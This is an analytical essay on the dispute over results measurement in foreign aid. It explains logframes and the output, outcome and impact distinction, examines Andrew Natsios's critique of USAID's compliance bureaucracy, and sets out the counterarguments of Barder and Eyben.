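# Counter-bureaucracy and the politics of evidence: the dispute over measuring results in foreign aid

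## How aid agencies set targets and report results

Results-based management in foreign aid means setting a project's targets in advance, measuring progress against indicators and reporting the figures to the funder. Most large donors now work this way. Since the early 2000s, many donor governments have also used measured results to plan and defend their entire aid budgets, a drive known as the results agenda.

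Two critiques from 2010 set out the main objections to measuring results in foreign aid. Andrew Natsios, a former head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), argued in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010) that the demand for numbers drives out the slow work of building institutions. USAID was the main American aid agency until 2025. Participants in the Big Push Back, a September 2010 meeting of researchers and practitioners that led to a network called the Big Push Forward, argued that results systems let donors decide what counts as knowledge and success. Defenders reply that without measurement nobody can tell useful aid from wasted aid. Both sides are arguing about a fairly small set of forms and procedures, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what agencies have to record in them.

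### The chain of reports

Suppose a donor government funds a four-year project to strengthen the health office of a rural district in a poor country. Its aid agency will probably hire a contractor, or give a grant to a non-governmental organisation (NGO), to do the work. The contractor then pays a local partner, say a nursing school, to train staff. The school sends its registers to the contractor, which sends a quarterly report to the agency's office in the country. That office reports to headquarters, which answers to a ministry and a legislature. USAID answered to the oversight committees of Congress and to the White House budget office. DFID, the British aid ministry from 1997 to 2020, answered to the Treasury and Parliament (Valters and Whitty, 2017, *The politics of the results agenda in DFID*).

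Results lose detail as they are passed up from projects to headquarters. The nursing school knows each nurse by name, the contractor reports that 120 nurses finished the course, and headquarters adds the 120 to nurses from thirty other countries so that a minister can give the legislature one figure. *The Politics of Results and Struggles over Value and Meaning* (Eyben, 2015) gives real examples of such totals. The Dutch government required its big international NGOs to combine data from many partners in many countries into a single worldwide planning table. DFID announced in 2011 that it would secure schooling for 11 million children by 2015.

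Economists call the trouble at each link a principal-agent problem. The principal pays for the work, and the agent who does it has its own aims and knows far more about what happened. As Eyben summarises the theory, agents pursue the principal's goals only when they judge that this also serves their own interests, so the principal has to supply incentives. She adds that this is one of several theories of human behaviour. A nurse, for example, may care more about patients than about a bonus. But the knowledge gap remains even when agents aren't selfish, because an honest contractor still knows things about the district that a legislator on another continent doesn't.

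The principal-agent problem is severe in aid. The chain is long, and everyone in the middle is an agent to the link above and a principal to the link below. The people who pay for the service are also not the people who use it. When a clinic in the donor country runs out of drugs, patients can complain to a politician who needs their votes. Mothers in the invented district neither vote nor pay taxes in the donor country, so their complaints have no obvious route to the people with the money.

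Under results-based management, a donor and a recipient agree beforehand on a result that someone far away can check, put a number on it, and let that number influence later funding decisions. In the strictest version, payment by results, the donor pays only after the result has been achieved. In 2014 the Global Partnership for Education, a multi-donor fund, adopted a model under which 30% of the money would be paid out on those terms.

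### The logframe, row by row

The agreement usually takes the form of a logical framework, or logframe. *The logical framework* (2015), by INTRAC, a non-profit that supports civil society organisations, describes the logframe as the most common and best-known planning tool in international development, used for everything from small projects to an organisation's core funding.

*The Logical Framework* (Practical Concepts Incorporated, 1979) explains why consultants designed the logframe for USAID, which had asked them in 1969 to look at how it evaluated projects. They found objectives so vague that nobody could say what success would look like. Managers justified their projects by the ultimate benefits but would not take responsibility for achieving them, because too much lay outside their control. Evaluators had no agreed targets, so they relied on their own ideas of good and bad, and the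 evaluations turned into quarrels. The logframe was meant to make evaluation a help to the manager "rather than a club that threatens him".

The logical framework, or logframe, is a one-page table with four rows. The bottom row lists the inputs, meaning the resources and activities. The next row up lists the outputs, which the manager undertakes to produce. The third gives the purpose, which is the reason for producing them, and the top row gives the goal, a wider aim to which this project and others contribute. Each step up the table is a hypothesis: the inputs will produce the outputs, the outputs will achieve the purpose, and achieving the purpose will contribute to the goal. Each step also depends on conditions that the manager can't control, which the designer lists in a column of assumptions. For example, a project that trains nurses to improve clinics might list the assumption that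 the nurses will stay in the district.

Practical Concepts Incorporated held managers less responsible for a project's purpose than for its outputs, because the purpose is less certain to be achieved. A manager who failed to deliver the outputs had to show why, but for the purpose had only to do what a reasonable person would do to achieve it. Later practice made project staff more accountable for the purpose. Under USAID's *The Logical Framework* (2012), a technical note for its staff, the project team is accountable for both.

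The remaining columns cover measurement. An indicator is the characteristic to be measured. Its baseline is the value before the project starts, and its target is the value the project should reach by a stated date with stated resources. USAID required a baseline and a target for every indicator and suggested one to three indicators for each result. It also told designers to name the data source at the outset and budget for collecting the data. If they could not measure something directly, they could use a proxy, such as the number of mobile phones per household in place of rural income.

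For the invented health project, a first draft might look like this.

| Level | Statement | Indicator (baseline → target) | Data source | Assumptions for the next step up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer young children die in the district | Deaths under age five per 1,000 live births (70 → 55) | Household survey | None: top level |
| Purpose | The health office plans, pays for and supervises its clinics after funding ends | Clinics that the office inspects each quarter (10% → 80%)? | Office records | Families use the clinics; no major epidemic |
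| Outputs | Nurses trained; clinics supplied; budgeting system in place | Nurses who pass the course (0 → 120); clinics with three months of basic drugs (4 → 20) | Training registers; delivery notes and spot checks | Nurses stay; the national ministry releases the district's budget on time |
| Inputs | Trainers, drugs, vehicles, two advisers | Spending and working days against plan | Project accounts | Customs officers release the drugs; the district appoints staff |

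Collecting the figures in the bottom two rows takes an afternoon. Spending figures come from the accounts, the number of nurses from a register, and the supply of drugs from delivery notes and a few surprise visits. All these figures are available when the report is due, and the contractor controls most of what affects them.

The purpose row has a question mark because the designer has no good indicator for it. The donor wants an office that keeps running after the funding ends, but the quarterly reports end by then too, so any earlier indicator is a proxy. Quarterly inspections may depend on the project's vehicles and fuel, and a budget that arrives on time may be the work of the two foreign advisers. The share of running costs that the district meets from its own funds is probably a better indicator, but it depends on a finance ministry that never signed the agreement. Natsios draws a similar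 contrast with vaccines. An NGO with USAID money can carry out a mass immunisation successfully. Giving a health ministry the money, training and equipment to do the same job usually has a less certain outcome, and it needs the consent and cooperation of the country's own leaders.

The goal row is easier to fill, because a household survey can count child deaths with or without the project. But the contractor can't easily claim credit for a fall in deaths, since another donor's bed nets, a good harvest or a new road could also cause one. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), the reference vocabulary of the main donor governments, distinguishes attribution from contribution. Attribution ties an observed change causally to a specific intervention, after accounting for other influences. Contribution is the part an intervention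 played alongside others. The contractor might show contribution by tracing how better-stocked clinics led to earlier treatment. To attribute a given share of the fall from 70 to 55, it would need an estimate of how many children would have died without the project.

### Output, outcome and impact

Many agencies now call the levels output, outcome and impact. Outcome roughly corresponds to purpose in the old table, and impact to goal. In the OECD definitions, outputs are the products, capital goods and services that result from an intervention, which can include new knowledge and skills. The implementing team controls them. Outcomes are the short-term and medium-term effects of the outputs, often changes in how institutions and people behave. Impacts are the higher-level, longer-term effects, which may be good or bad, intended or not. The 120 trained nurses are an output, an office that supervises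 its own clinics is an outcome, and fewer child deaths are an impact.

INTRAC's *Outputs, outcomes and impact* (2023) points out that, in practice, whether a result is called an output or an outcome depends on who is reporting it. If an NGO trains a partner's eye surgeons, the training is the NGO's output and the operations they then perform are an outcome. For an organisation that operates on patients itself, the same operations are an output. Likewise, an inspection visit in the invented district is an output for the health office and an outcome for the donor who strengthened the office. This makes it hard for a headquarters to add up results across countries using one master list of "output indicators" and "outcome indicators".

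The meaning of "impact" is also ambiguous, and this ambiguity is more central to the dispute. The OECD's notes on impact cover lasting changes in systems and norms as well as effects on people's well-being. INTRAC reports that many civil society organisations prefer a definition centred on lasting or significant change in people's lives. Under the broader definition, a health office that still works ten years later could itself count as an impact, whereas under the narrower one it matters only as a means of improving people's health, and someone has to check whether their health has improved. The word "results" doesn't resolve the ambiguity because it can refer to outputs, outcomes or impacts, so an agency that reports "results" may mean that it trained nurses or that children's lives were saved.

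### Audit, monitoring and evaluation

Critics of measurement often fail to distinguish between auditing, monitoring and evaluation, which different people carry out at different times. A financial auditor checks whether the project complied with the rules, such as whether the contractor bought the vehicles through a proper tender and whether the receipts match the accounts. Performance monitoring means continuously collecting data to compare progress with the expected results. In the invented project, this is the quarterly count of nurses and drugs. An evaluator assesses the design, execution and results, and may conclude that the project was a bad idea even though everyone did what they had promised. Evaluation can happen before, during or after a project. An impact evaluation tries to establish what the project caused, sometimes by comparing the district with a similar one that had no project.

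An auditor, a monitor and an evaluator could reach different verdicts on the same health office. The auditor finds every receipt, the monitoring reports show 120 nurses on schedule, and an evaluator who returns two years after the money ended finds the vehicles out of use and nobody inspecting the clinics. The roles overlap somewhat, because some auditors carry out performance audits, which the OECD describes as concerned with relevance, efficiency and effectiveness. The distinction still matters for judging the critics' evidence. Natsios, for instance, counts legal compliance, accounting rules and quantitative indicators as parts of one system of control. But a government could cut its procurement paperwork and keep every indicator, or do the reverse, so evidence that one does harm doesn't show that the other does.

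### Where the tools came from

Donors put this machinery together over about fifty years, and much of it came from outside aid.

- 1961–65: Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, introduced planning-programming-budgeting at the Pentagon. Officials grouped spending by military objective and compared the costs of different ways of reaching it. President Johnson extended the system to civilian agencies in 1965. Valters and Whitty trace "value for money", as a tool for auditing performance, to this system.
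- 1969–71: USAID commissioned the study that led to the logframe, tested the new table in 1970 and introduced it in 30 country programmes over 1970 and 1971. Canada's aid agency decided in 1975 to use it worldwide. INTRAC gives the logframe a military origin and a period of development at NASA. Practical Concepts Incorporated, whose staff designed it, claimed a looser debt, to experience with early satellite launches and the Polaris submarine.
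- 1993: The US Congress passed the Government Performance and Results Act. It obliged federal agencies, USAID among them, to write multi-year strategic plans, set measurable annual goals and report each year on whether they had met them.
- 2002: Governments met at Monterrey in Mexico for a United Nations conference on financing for development. Eyben dates the wide spread of "results" through the aid sector from this meeting. A year later donors set up a joint working group on managing for development results.
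- 2005: Donor and recipient governments adopted the Paris Declaration on how to make aid more effective. Managing for results is one of its five principles, next to recipient countries' ownership of their own plans, alignment with those plans, coordination among donors and mutual accountability. The signatories also agreed on a system for monitoring their own progress.
- 2007–11: DFID revised its logframe more than once. It made baseline figures compulsory, and reviewers began to judge projects by whether they had delivered their outputs and met their planned targets, where earlier reviewers had asked whether a project was on track to reach its outcome. After the change of government in 2010, DFID put more weight on the results chain and added a "business case", a written justification for each project. Switzerland published a similar logframe in 2011, with baselines and key performance indicators.

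## Natsios's case against the counter-bureaucracy

Natsios ran USAID from 2001 until January 2006, having managed its disaster relief around 1990. Between those jobs he headed overseas programmes at World Vision. David Rieff, in The New Republic's *Losing Hearts and Minds*, describes World Vision as the largest faith-based relief agency and a major recipient of American aid money. So Natsios had both demanded reports and written them. By 2010 he was teaching at Georgetown University and was a visiting fellow at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, which published his essay. He based it mostly on his own career and on interviews and emails with former colleagues. He says he looked for research on how compliance rules affect American aid programmes and found none.

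Natsios describes two groups in an aid agency. Technical staff know about health, farming or government. Compliance staff, such as auditors, accountants, lawyers and contracts officers, make sure that the agency obeys the law and can show quick, countable success. Natsios accepts that an agency needs both, but he objects that the compliance side had grown over several decades until it was deciding what kind of aid the agency gave.

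### Who watches the agency

The word "counter-bureaucracy" comes from William Gormley, a political scientist at Georgetown. He used it for a lasting government agency whose main job is to monitor, criticise and improve other agencies. Natsios counts these bodies among the ones that watched USAID:

- the Inspector General, an auditor and investigator attached to the agency who also reports to Congress;
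- the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president;
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress;
- the Office of the Director of Foreign Assistance, which the State Department set up in 2006 and which issued hundreds of standard indicators;
- the special inspectors general for Iraq and Afghanistan;
- the oversight committees of Congress.

Natsios's list also includes laws, such as the 1,977-page Federal Acquisition Regulations, which govern how agencies buy things. This goes beyond Gormley's definition, which covers only agencies.

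Natsios explains why controls accumulate by drawing on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose course on bureaucracy he took at Harvard in 1980. Wilson quotes Senator Daniel Moynihan's "Iron Law of Emulation," which holds that when one branch of government finds a new way to control the bureaucracy, the other branches copy it. Natsios adds that each audit or evaluation that exposed a weakness at USAID led to another control. At one point, three separate bodies were evaluating the agency's capacity-building work in Iraq.

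Natsios saw the problem embodied in Herbert Beckington, a Marine Corps general who was USAID's Inspector General from 1977 to 1994. Beckington told the *Washington Post* that the agency had a higher rate of white-collar crime than downtown Detroit. A senior officer told Natsios that Beckington would typically announce waste, fraud and mismanagement in an audit, then cite missed deadlines, slow implementation and unfinished projects. In 1992 Senator John Glenn, who chaired the committee on government affairs, wrote to Beckington that something was fundamentally wrong between his office and the agency. Newspapers also printed photographs of investigators leading two senior officers away in handcuffs. Natsios believes this scene did more than any other event to push aid officers towards compliance.

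Natsios argues that the auditors mistook the normal delays of development work for mismanagement. Weak ministries work slowly, and an agency that lets local people help design and run a project has to negotiate with them, so the project will run late. This is plausible, but he goes too far in claiming that a project that finishes on schedule with its paperwork in order has usually neglected local ownership. Many late projects are badly run, and he offers no test for distinguishing them from projects delayed for the reasons he gives.

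Natsios's own time in disaster relief provides better evidence. His bureau worked in civil wars and failed states, where it was hard to account for money, but Beckington left it alone. Natsios later concluded that relief was safe because it was popular, fast and visible, and had results that people could count. If weak accounting had been Beckington's main concern, the war zones would have been an obvious place to start. This is one man's recollection of one inspector, but it suggests that countable results protected a programme from scrutiny.

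### Wilson's four kinds of agency

Wilson sorted government agencies into four types, based on whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results. Natsios uses these types as the framework for his essay.

| Kind of agency | Can managers observe the work? | Can they observe the outcome? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Social Security Administration, which pays pensions |
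| Procedural | Yes | No | Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects workplaces |
| Craft | Hardly | Yes | Army Corps of Engineers |
| Coping | No | No | A police department, or the State Department |

Natsios classes USAID as a craft agency in some sectors and a coping agency in others. Emergency relief, family planning and disease control are craft work. Headquarters can't watch a relief team in a war zone, but it can check the death rate, and USAID treats more than one death per 10,000 people per day as a crisis that requires action. He doesn't list the coping programmes, but advising a justice ministry would presumably be one. Managers don't hear most of an adviser's conversations, and nobody can be sure for years whether the courts have improved.

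Natsios argues that reforms from the 1990s onwards tried to turn USAID from a mixed agency into a production agency, whose inputs, outputs and outcomes could all be inspected. The main reform was the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which USAID applied more zealously than other agencies did. Wilson had warned that managers of production agencies may focus mostly on the outcomes that are easiest to measure. Natsios thinks this happened at USAID once Washington began to treat it as a production agency.

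Wilson's framework supports Natsios less than he suggests, however. By Wilson's definition, managers of a craft agency can observe its outcomes, so measuring outcomes is a sensible way to run one. Natsios himself classifies relief and much of USAID's health work as craft. He therefore has to base his objection to indicators on the coping programmes.

### Three kinds of aid and one rule

Natsios divides USAID's work into three kinds. Service delivery means handing out food and bed nets, immunising children, or building schools and roads. Institution building means training the staff of a ministry, company or charity and helping it develop business systems, regular procedures and a working culture of its own, so that it can carry on without aid. Policy reform means long discussions with ministers, members of parliament, business people and local organisations about changing laws and policies.

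The results of service delivery are easy to count, but institution building and policy reform take much longer and depend on people in power, who may lose from them. Natsios regards these two as transformational because he thinks development fundamentally means building institutions that can provide services and protect rights after the aid ends. He thinks service delivery should be subordinate to that task.

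Natsios concludes that the programmes an agency can measure most precisely and easily are the least transformational, and that "those programs that are most transformational are the least measurable". He calls this a central principle of development theory.

Natsios supports his case with examples. After the Taliban fell in 2001, USAID paid to organise the two national assemblies, or Loya Jirgas, that led to a new Afghan constitution. Its partner, the Asia Foundation, hired 62 foreign staff for the logistics and recruited two constitutional scholars, an Australian and a Kenyan, to advise the Afghan leaders. Natsios asks how anyone could have measured the result in numbers, or the result of the American constitutional convention of 1787. The Taliban set the Afghan constitution aside when they retook power in 2021. A later evaluator would have to record that, but it hardly proves that the logistics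 were a mistake.

He also cites the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, who argued that poor people need formal title to their homes and businesses. USAID supplied more than 90% of the budget of de Soto's research centre from 1982 to 2002. Natsios credits the centre's work with changing how governments across the developing world think about property, and says USAID's support for such local think tanks was declining because they had trouble producing measurable outcomes. His favourite example is USAID's scholarships for officials and civil-society workers from developing countries. The agency awarded 17,000 to 18,000 of them in the 1980s, and its officers repeatedly told him that scholarships were its most successful kind of programme. By 2010 the figure was below 1,000 a year. He blames the fall on demands for controls and for outcome figures that scholarships can't produce quickly.

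### How the pressure reaches a programme

Natsios writes that USAID faces stiff consequences if it disobeys the watchdogs, but no law or regulation penalises the agency if its officers stop talking to a country's officials and civic groups about reform. The same imbalance affects individual officers, since a bad audit or a failed programme can end a career even if the officer designed the programme well.

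Suppose an officer in the invented health district can fund one of two projects. In one, an American contractor stocks the clinics and treats patients. In the other, advisers spend eight years helping the district office run the clinics itself. The contractor can report patient numbers in the first quarter and already has an accounting system that satisfies federal auditors. The district office has to learn the accounting first, will spend the money slowly, and may have only meetings to report for years. An officer who thinks the second project is better for the district still has good reasons to choose the first. When many officers choose this way, the agency needs more people who can manage large contracts and fewer who know how to reform a health system. Headquarters sees that the projects with countable results have the best records and asks for more of them.

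Natsios lists eight effects of this pressure on USAID:

1. More money goes to large, familiar contractors and charities that know the federal rules. A $1 million grant to a small organisation costs the agency as much to process as a $20 million contract.
2. Officers avoid risk, so new partners, technologies and methods become exceptions.
3. Partners' overheads rise, because they have to hire people to account for every dollar and measure everything.
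4. Compliance officers displace technical experts. A former mission director, Ken Schofield, estimated that USAID had hired at least a third of its career officers for compliance duties. In 2001 it had six engineers, where it had hundreds in the 1980s.
5. Compliance officers make more of the decisions about which organisations to fund.
6. Measurable activities crowd out those that are harder to measure, which moves the agency from institution building and policy reform towards service delivery.
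7. Reporting takes up so much of officers' time that they neglect implementation, which the agency's own evaluators had long identified as its weak point.
8. Programmes get shorter. Natsios says that they typically ran for ten years before the 1990s and that the horizon had since shrunk to one. He cites nothing for either figure.

Ninth, he adds, USAID cut its funding for local charities, think tanks and universities, and rarely paid money directly into a recipient government's treasury, a method called budget support. Natsios himself fears that corrupt officials in weak states would capture budget support, but he objects to letting auditors decide whether to give it to the half-dozen countries he thinks could use it well.

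The sixth item on the list, the crowding-out claim, again comes from Wilson, who wrote that work with measurable outcomes tends to drive out work without them. But Natsios also quotes Wilson's observation that subordinates have resources of their own, which complicates the claim. Some will ignore the measured activities at a risk to their careers. Others will decide "they want stats, we'll give 'em stats" and produce enough figures to keep managers happy while they get on with what they consider good work. An agency full of the second group would send misleading reports to headquarters and still do much of its old work in the field. Evidence of crowding out therefore has to show that money and effort moved, not just that the reports are full of easy numbers.

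### What he would change

Natsios wants to protect three functions of the Inspector General and the Government Accountability Office that he considers essential: auditing the accounts, investigating theft, and warning about weak management systems. He also grants that Beckington was right about the risks of spending money in countries with weak institutions. But he objects to a fourth function, the programme audit, in which auditors judge whether a project has achieved its objectives.

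Natsios mainly proposes that USAID negotiate exemptions from quantitative measurement for programmes where short-term indicators make little sense. He would include scholarships, local think tanks, conflict prevention, institution building, economic growth, and advice on democracy and governance. That would leave mostly service delivery under the existing system. For programmes that could be measured but lack good indicators, he wants Congress to pay for developing them.

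He would then evaluate service delivery, institution building and policy reform by different methods. He favours what he calls field impact evaluations for the last two and for some service delivery. USAID's evaluation centre ran these until the agency's leadership abolished the centre after he left. A team of specialists would visit several countries with the same kind of programme and interview the people it was supposed to help. One team asked hundreds of Asian farmers about the advisory services USAID had set up for them. A large majority said the services were no use, and USAID phased them out. Natsios would have these evaluations replace the programme audits, the budget office's ratings and the State Department's indicators. He would house the evaluators in the Inspector General's office to keep them independent, but staff the unit with development specialists.

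This demand for better evidence shows that Natsios is far from opposing evaluation itself. Interviews have limits, though. Farmers can say whether an adviser helped them, but they can't easily say what their harvests would have been without that help. Officials whose institutions a programme is meant to strengthen may praise it because it pays for their vehicles.

Natsios also wants Washington to stop judging programmes by how fast they spend. From the start of the Afghan and Iraq wars, budget officials and White House national security staff met every month to ask the aid agencies for their spending rates, known at USAID as burn rates. He calls this perhaps the most destructive of the budget office's practices. Consulting Afghans or Iraqis slowed spending, so officers had a reason to bypass them and give the money to big contractors.

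Finally, Natsios would move decisions to the field, on Wilson's principle that authority belongs at the lowest level where all the essential information is available. He proposes that the officer who designs a project run it to the end, and that the project last as long as that officer's posting. Promotion and bonuses would then depend partly on an evaluation that allows for events outside the officer's control. Tying projects and rewards to a posting conflicts with the rest of the essay. A posting usually lasts a few years, much less time than he says institution building needs. An officer whose bonus depends on an evaluation at the end of a posting also has a strong reason to choose work that will look good by then, which is the incentive Natsios set out to remove.

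Natsios also argues that aid in places like Iraq, Pakistan and Afghanistan mostly serves foreign policy, so Congress should let USAID judge it by political standards, such as whether it wins hearts and minds or props up a fragile ally. In an early response in The New Republic, Rieff, who otherwise praised the essay highly, objected that these aims conflict with each other. The slow institution building that Natsios recommends elsewhere might win over ordinary Afghans, Rieff argued, but payments to warlords hardly would. To apply a political standard, USAID would still have to specify whose support the aid was meant to win.

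### Does the rule hold?

Natsios supports his "central principle of development theory" with examples but gives no source for it. Much of its force comes from how he defines his terms. If development means building institutions, then institution building is transformational by definition, and the principle amounts to the claim that institutions are harder to measure than deliveries. That is probably true, but it doesn't follow that the measurable programmes do less good.

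Cate Rogers, an Australian aid official on leave to do a doctorate, raised this problem in Devpolicy's *USAID* (2010). She noted that many people doubt whether outsiders can transform a country. The economist William Easterly had argued in 2007 that aid should stop trying to achieve development and instead pay for specific tasks that people clearly want done. If he is right, an agency that moves its money from ministries to vaccines is spending it where it works. The argument therefore depends on whether aid can build institutions, an empirical question that the rule doesn't settle.

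Some of Natsios's own examples don't fit the rule either. He admires the Green Revolution, the spread of new crop varieties and farming methods associated with the agronomist Norman Borlaug. It transformed whole economies, and harvests are about as easy to count as anything in aid. Natsios also commends the figure in Borlaug's obituary, 300 million lives saved, as a public metric that works, though he notes that it took decades to arrive.

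Delay explains many of his other examples too. When USAID helped to set up a network of basic health clinics across Afghanistan, Natsios's health staff told him that measurable results would take at least six or seven years. By 2008, he reports, mortality among children under five had fallen by 26% since the Taliban lost power. Other causes may have contributed, but the programme built institutions and still had a measurable outcome. Internal evaluations had confirmed the value of the scholarships, he writes, and a study he commissioned found effects of democracy aid, some of which appeared only later. In all these cases, the "unmeasurable" results could be measured, but not in time for the next annual report. Longer reporting periods would solve this without exempting the programmes from measurement.

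Waiting longer does not make every result measurable. Natsios asks how an agency could prove that it had prevented a war that never broke out. It could never prove this for a single country, because nobody can observe what would have happened there without the aid. The effects of de Soto's ideas can be measured only in part. Nobody can put a figure on the quality of a public debate, but evaluators could examine what happened after governments acted on his proposals. Natsios concedes that some of the effects de Soto predicted did not appear, while other, unexpected benefits did. A funder relying only on de Soto's reputation would not have known this.

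Measurement depends on money as well as time. Natsios observes that USAID has robust indicators for health services because Congress paid it to develop them, and that Congress never did the same for other sectors. Some of the work he calls unmeasurable may just lack a measure because nobody has paid to develop one. A reader commenting on Rogers's Devpolicy post made a similar point about malaria. The American programme counted the bed nets it shipped and handed out. It could also have looked at infection and anaemia in household surveys, often using data others had already collected, and tracked the number, qualifications and turnover of staff in the national malaria office. The staffing data would have been a rough measure of the office as an institution.

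The rule also doesn't help an agency spot useless programmes. Transformational work may be hard to measure, but so is a training course that changes nothing, and an agency that exempts both from indicators will find it harder to tell them apart. Another commenter on the same post objected that "capacity" had become immune from criticism, even though endless courses and planning workshops had shown little sign of strengthening governments. He said frustration with this was partly why politicians had begun to demand results, and complained that Natsios never says what the new measures for institution building would be. Rogers agreed that the essay doesn't dwell on USAID's own failures at setting targets and measuring results, which had helped the watchdogs gain influence.

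### Three kinds of control under one name

The larger weakness is that Natsios blames procurement law, audit and performance indicators together, although his eight effects have different causes. Small organisations lose out mainly because they can't comply with the Federal Acquisition Regulations or keep accounts to federal standards. Lawyers and procurement officers rise to the top of the agency for much the same reason. Indicators are probably the main cause of crowding out, and they probably also contribute to higher overheads, lost staff time and the fear of risk.

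The burn rate is the clearest case of the confusion. Spending is an input and does not measure what the money achieved. A supporter of measuring results would object to the burn rate as strongly as Natsios does. Nancy Birdsall, the think tank's president, wrote in her foreword that the essay had strengthened her support for paying governments by results. Natsios also contradicts himself about how controls affect the pace of spending. In the main text he says that controls favour big contractors because they spend fastest. But in a note on a 2005 study from Senegal, he says that relying on big contractors slows spending down. The study found that donors who delegated more decisions to field offices spent faster.

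Even crowding out has possible explanations other than indicators. Natsios thinks donors moved towards health largely because health outcomes are easy to measure. But he also observes that health aid has no organised opposition in donor countries, whereas agricultural aid is opposed by environmental groups and farm lobbies there, and governance programmes threaten powerful people in recipient countries. Those political pressures would push money towards health even if nobody measured results. Natsios doesn't try to separate their effect from that of measurement, and the essay's evidence wouldn't allow it.

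### How the term spread

Rieff thought Natsios had virtually no chance of starting a debate among people able to change policy. But the phrase "obsessive measurement disorder" spread well beyond foreign aid. The historian Jerry Muller took it up in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), a book about the misuse of numbers in medicine, schools, policing and business. He quotes both the diagnosis and Natsios's central rule to argue that counting leads agencies to neglect the training of civil servants and judges, though he thinks metrics can help when they complement judgement based on experience. Sullivan's *Obsessive Measurement Disorder* (2019), a health-policy article reviewing Muller's book, used the phrase as its headline. Within the aid world, The Foreign Service Journal's *A Clash of Bureaucracies* (2021) recommended Natsios's essay to readers preparing for a new administration and repeated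 the rule as a lesson that officers quickly learn in the field. Repetition has made the rule familiar without supplying the evidence that Natsios left out.

Natsios defined obsessive measurement disorder as the belief that counting everything in government programmes will produce better policy and management. Alexius and Vähämäki (2024), in *Obsessive Measurement Disorder or Pragmatic Bureaucracy?*, credit him with coining the term but use it for a condition in which organisations become so preoccupied with measurement and formal control that they risk losing touch with their mission. The difference affects what counts as evidence, because an official can think indicators are pointless and still spend the week filling them in, while another can believe in them and run an excellent programme. Alexius and Vähämäki looked for the condition in Swedish-funded aid, through about 80 interviews with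 people who manage projects, and were surprised to find less of it than they had feared. Most interviewees followed the rules where they made sense and used their own judgement where they didn't, much as one would expect from Wilson's remark about subordinates.

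## The case for measuring results

Defenders of measurement want the figures for different purposes, so an objection that defeats one purpose may leave the others standing. Owen Barder, a British development economist, noticed this at a meeting in Berlin, where speakers on a panel used the phrase "results agenda" for quite different things. In *What are the results agenda?* he distinguishes four aims:

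- justifying aid to taxpayers, who want to know that their money makes a difference abroad;
- improving aid, by finding out what works and moving money to the programmes that do the most good;
- managing aid agencies, whose leaders want to stop them from spreading across too many countries and sectors;
- managing complexity, because nobody can plan in advance how a country's institutions will improve, and reformers have to take small steps, see which ones help and build on those.

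Tord Steiro, a reader, proposed a fifth aim, which is to show the intended beneficiaries that a programme is working. A colleague had told him of indicators that were awkward to report to donors. The agency couldn't change them, because the beneficiaries had agreed to them as the test of whether the programme served their interests.

Barder thinks the four aims are broadly compatible but have different consequences. An agency that mainly wants to impress taxpayers has little reason to publicise its failures, yet nobody can improve aid without finding them. Such an agency may prefer handing out bed nets now to spending ten years on a health ministry. It will also probably add results to everything it already reports, whereas someone who wants room for local experiment would replace the other reporting with results. John Burton, another reader, wasn't persuaded by the point about failure, because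 he thought a donor that catches a failing project early and fixes it should reassure taxpayers.

Natsios objects mostly to measures that favour quick, countable work. Rosalind Eyben, a former chief social development adviser at DFID and an organiser of the Big Push Forward, objects to the donor's power to choose the measure. The two objections apply more to some of the five aims than to others.

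| Aim | What it requires | Does Natsios's objection apply? | Does Eyben's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify aid to taxpayers | Simple totals, soon | Yes: quick deliveries produce the best totals | Yes: the donor picks totals that appeal at home |
| Improve aid | Honest reports of failure; estimates of what the aid caused | Only if evaluators look too early | Yes: someone has to decide what counts as better |
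| Manage agencies | Figures that headquarters can compare | Yes: one template for unlike kinds of work | Yes: headquarters chooses the figures |
| Manage complexity | Fast feedback and freedom to change the plan | Mostly no | Only if the donor fixes the outcome |
| Show beneficiaries that aid works | Indicators that they accept | Only if they too prefer quick deliveries | Hardly |

Both critics have a strong case against an agency that collects figures mainly for taxpayers. Barder partly agrees, and warns that people who measure results only for that purpose may design a system that doesn't serve the other purposes.

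He thinks a programme that spends significant sums should either rest on rigorous evidence from earlier programmes or start small, with an evaluation attached. He doesn't want every project evaluated, any more than he wants a doctor to run a trial for every prescription. In another article, *Seven worries about focusing on results, and how to manage them*, he suggests a ceiling of perhaps £10 million for programmes without rigorous evidence, unless they are run as trials. Donors would report only on indicators that the recipient country had chosen or that all donors shared. They would also judge their portfolios as a whole, so that they could make some risky, long-term investments.

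Barder accepts that demanding results could reduce funding for long-term work, but says there was no sign of this when he wrote. Before DFID reviewed its country programmes, several staff had privately feared that the money would go to superficial projects whose results were easy to measure. All of them told him afterwards that the fear was unfounded. A reader replied that DFID's companion review of multilateral agencies had rewarded tangible deliveries over capacity building. The staff's private assurances, given soon after the review, are weak evidence about where the money went in later years.

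Barder's argument about politicians is more persuasive. Ministers are under pressure to buy from domestic firms, respond to the latest headline, spread aid thinly across many countries and projects, and pay for things that photograph well. They can see the benefits of giving in to this pressure, but they can't see what people in poor countries lose unless somebody measures what the aid achieved. If he is right, measuring results restrains the donor's own government as well as the recipients of its money.

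### Who decides when nobody sets objectives

In March 2011, Eyben debated such restraint with Claire Melamed of the Overseas Development Institute, a London think tank, on From Poverty to Power, Duncan Green's blog for Oxfam. Eyben (2011), in *‘Stuff happens’*, compared the results agenda to redecorating her bathroom. She could get value for money by asking for two quotations, because she knew what she wanted and how a decorator would do it. She argued that poverty isn't like that, and that donors who treat it that way may count vaccinated babies while neglecting the health system that has to vaccinate the next generation. By her account, the global campaign had eliminated polio from all but four countries by 2006, but two years later the disease had reappeared in nineteen others.

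Eyben wanted donors to rely more on trust and good relationships. She quoted Sheela Patel of SPARC, an Indian organisation that supports federations of slum dwellers. SPARC's early funders let communities set the priorities, and the organisation grew to work with about 750,000 households. Patel doubted that any donor would give a new organisation the same freedom today.

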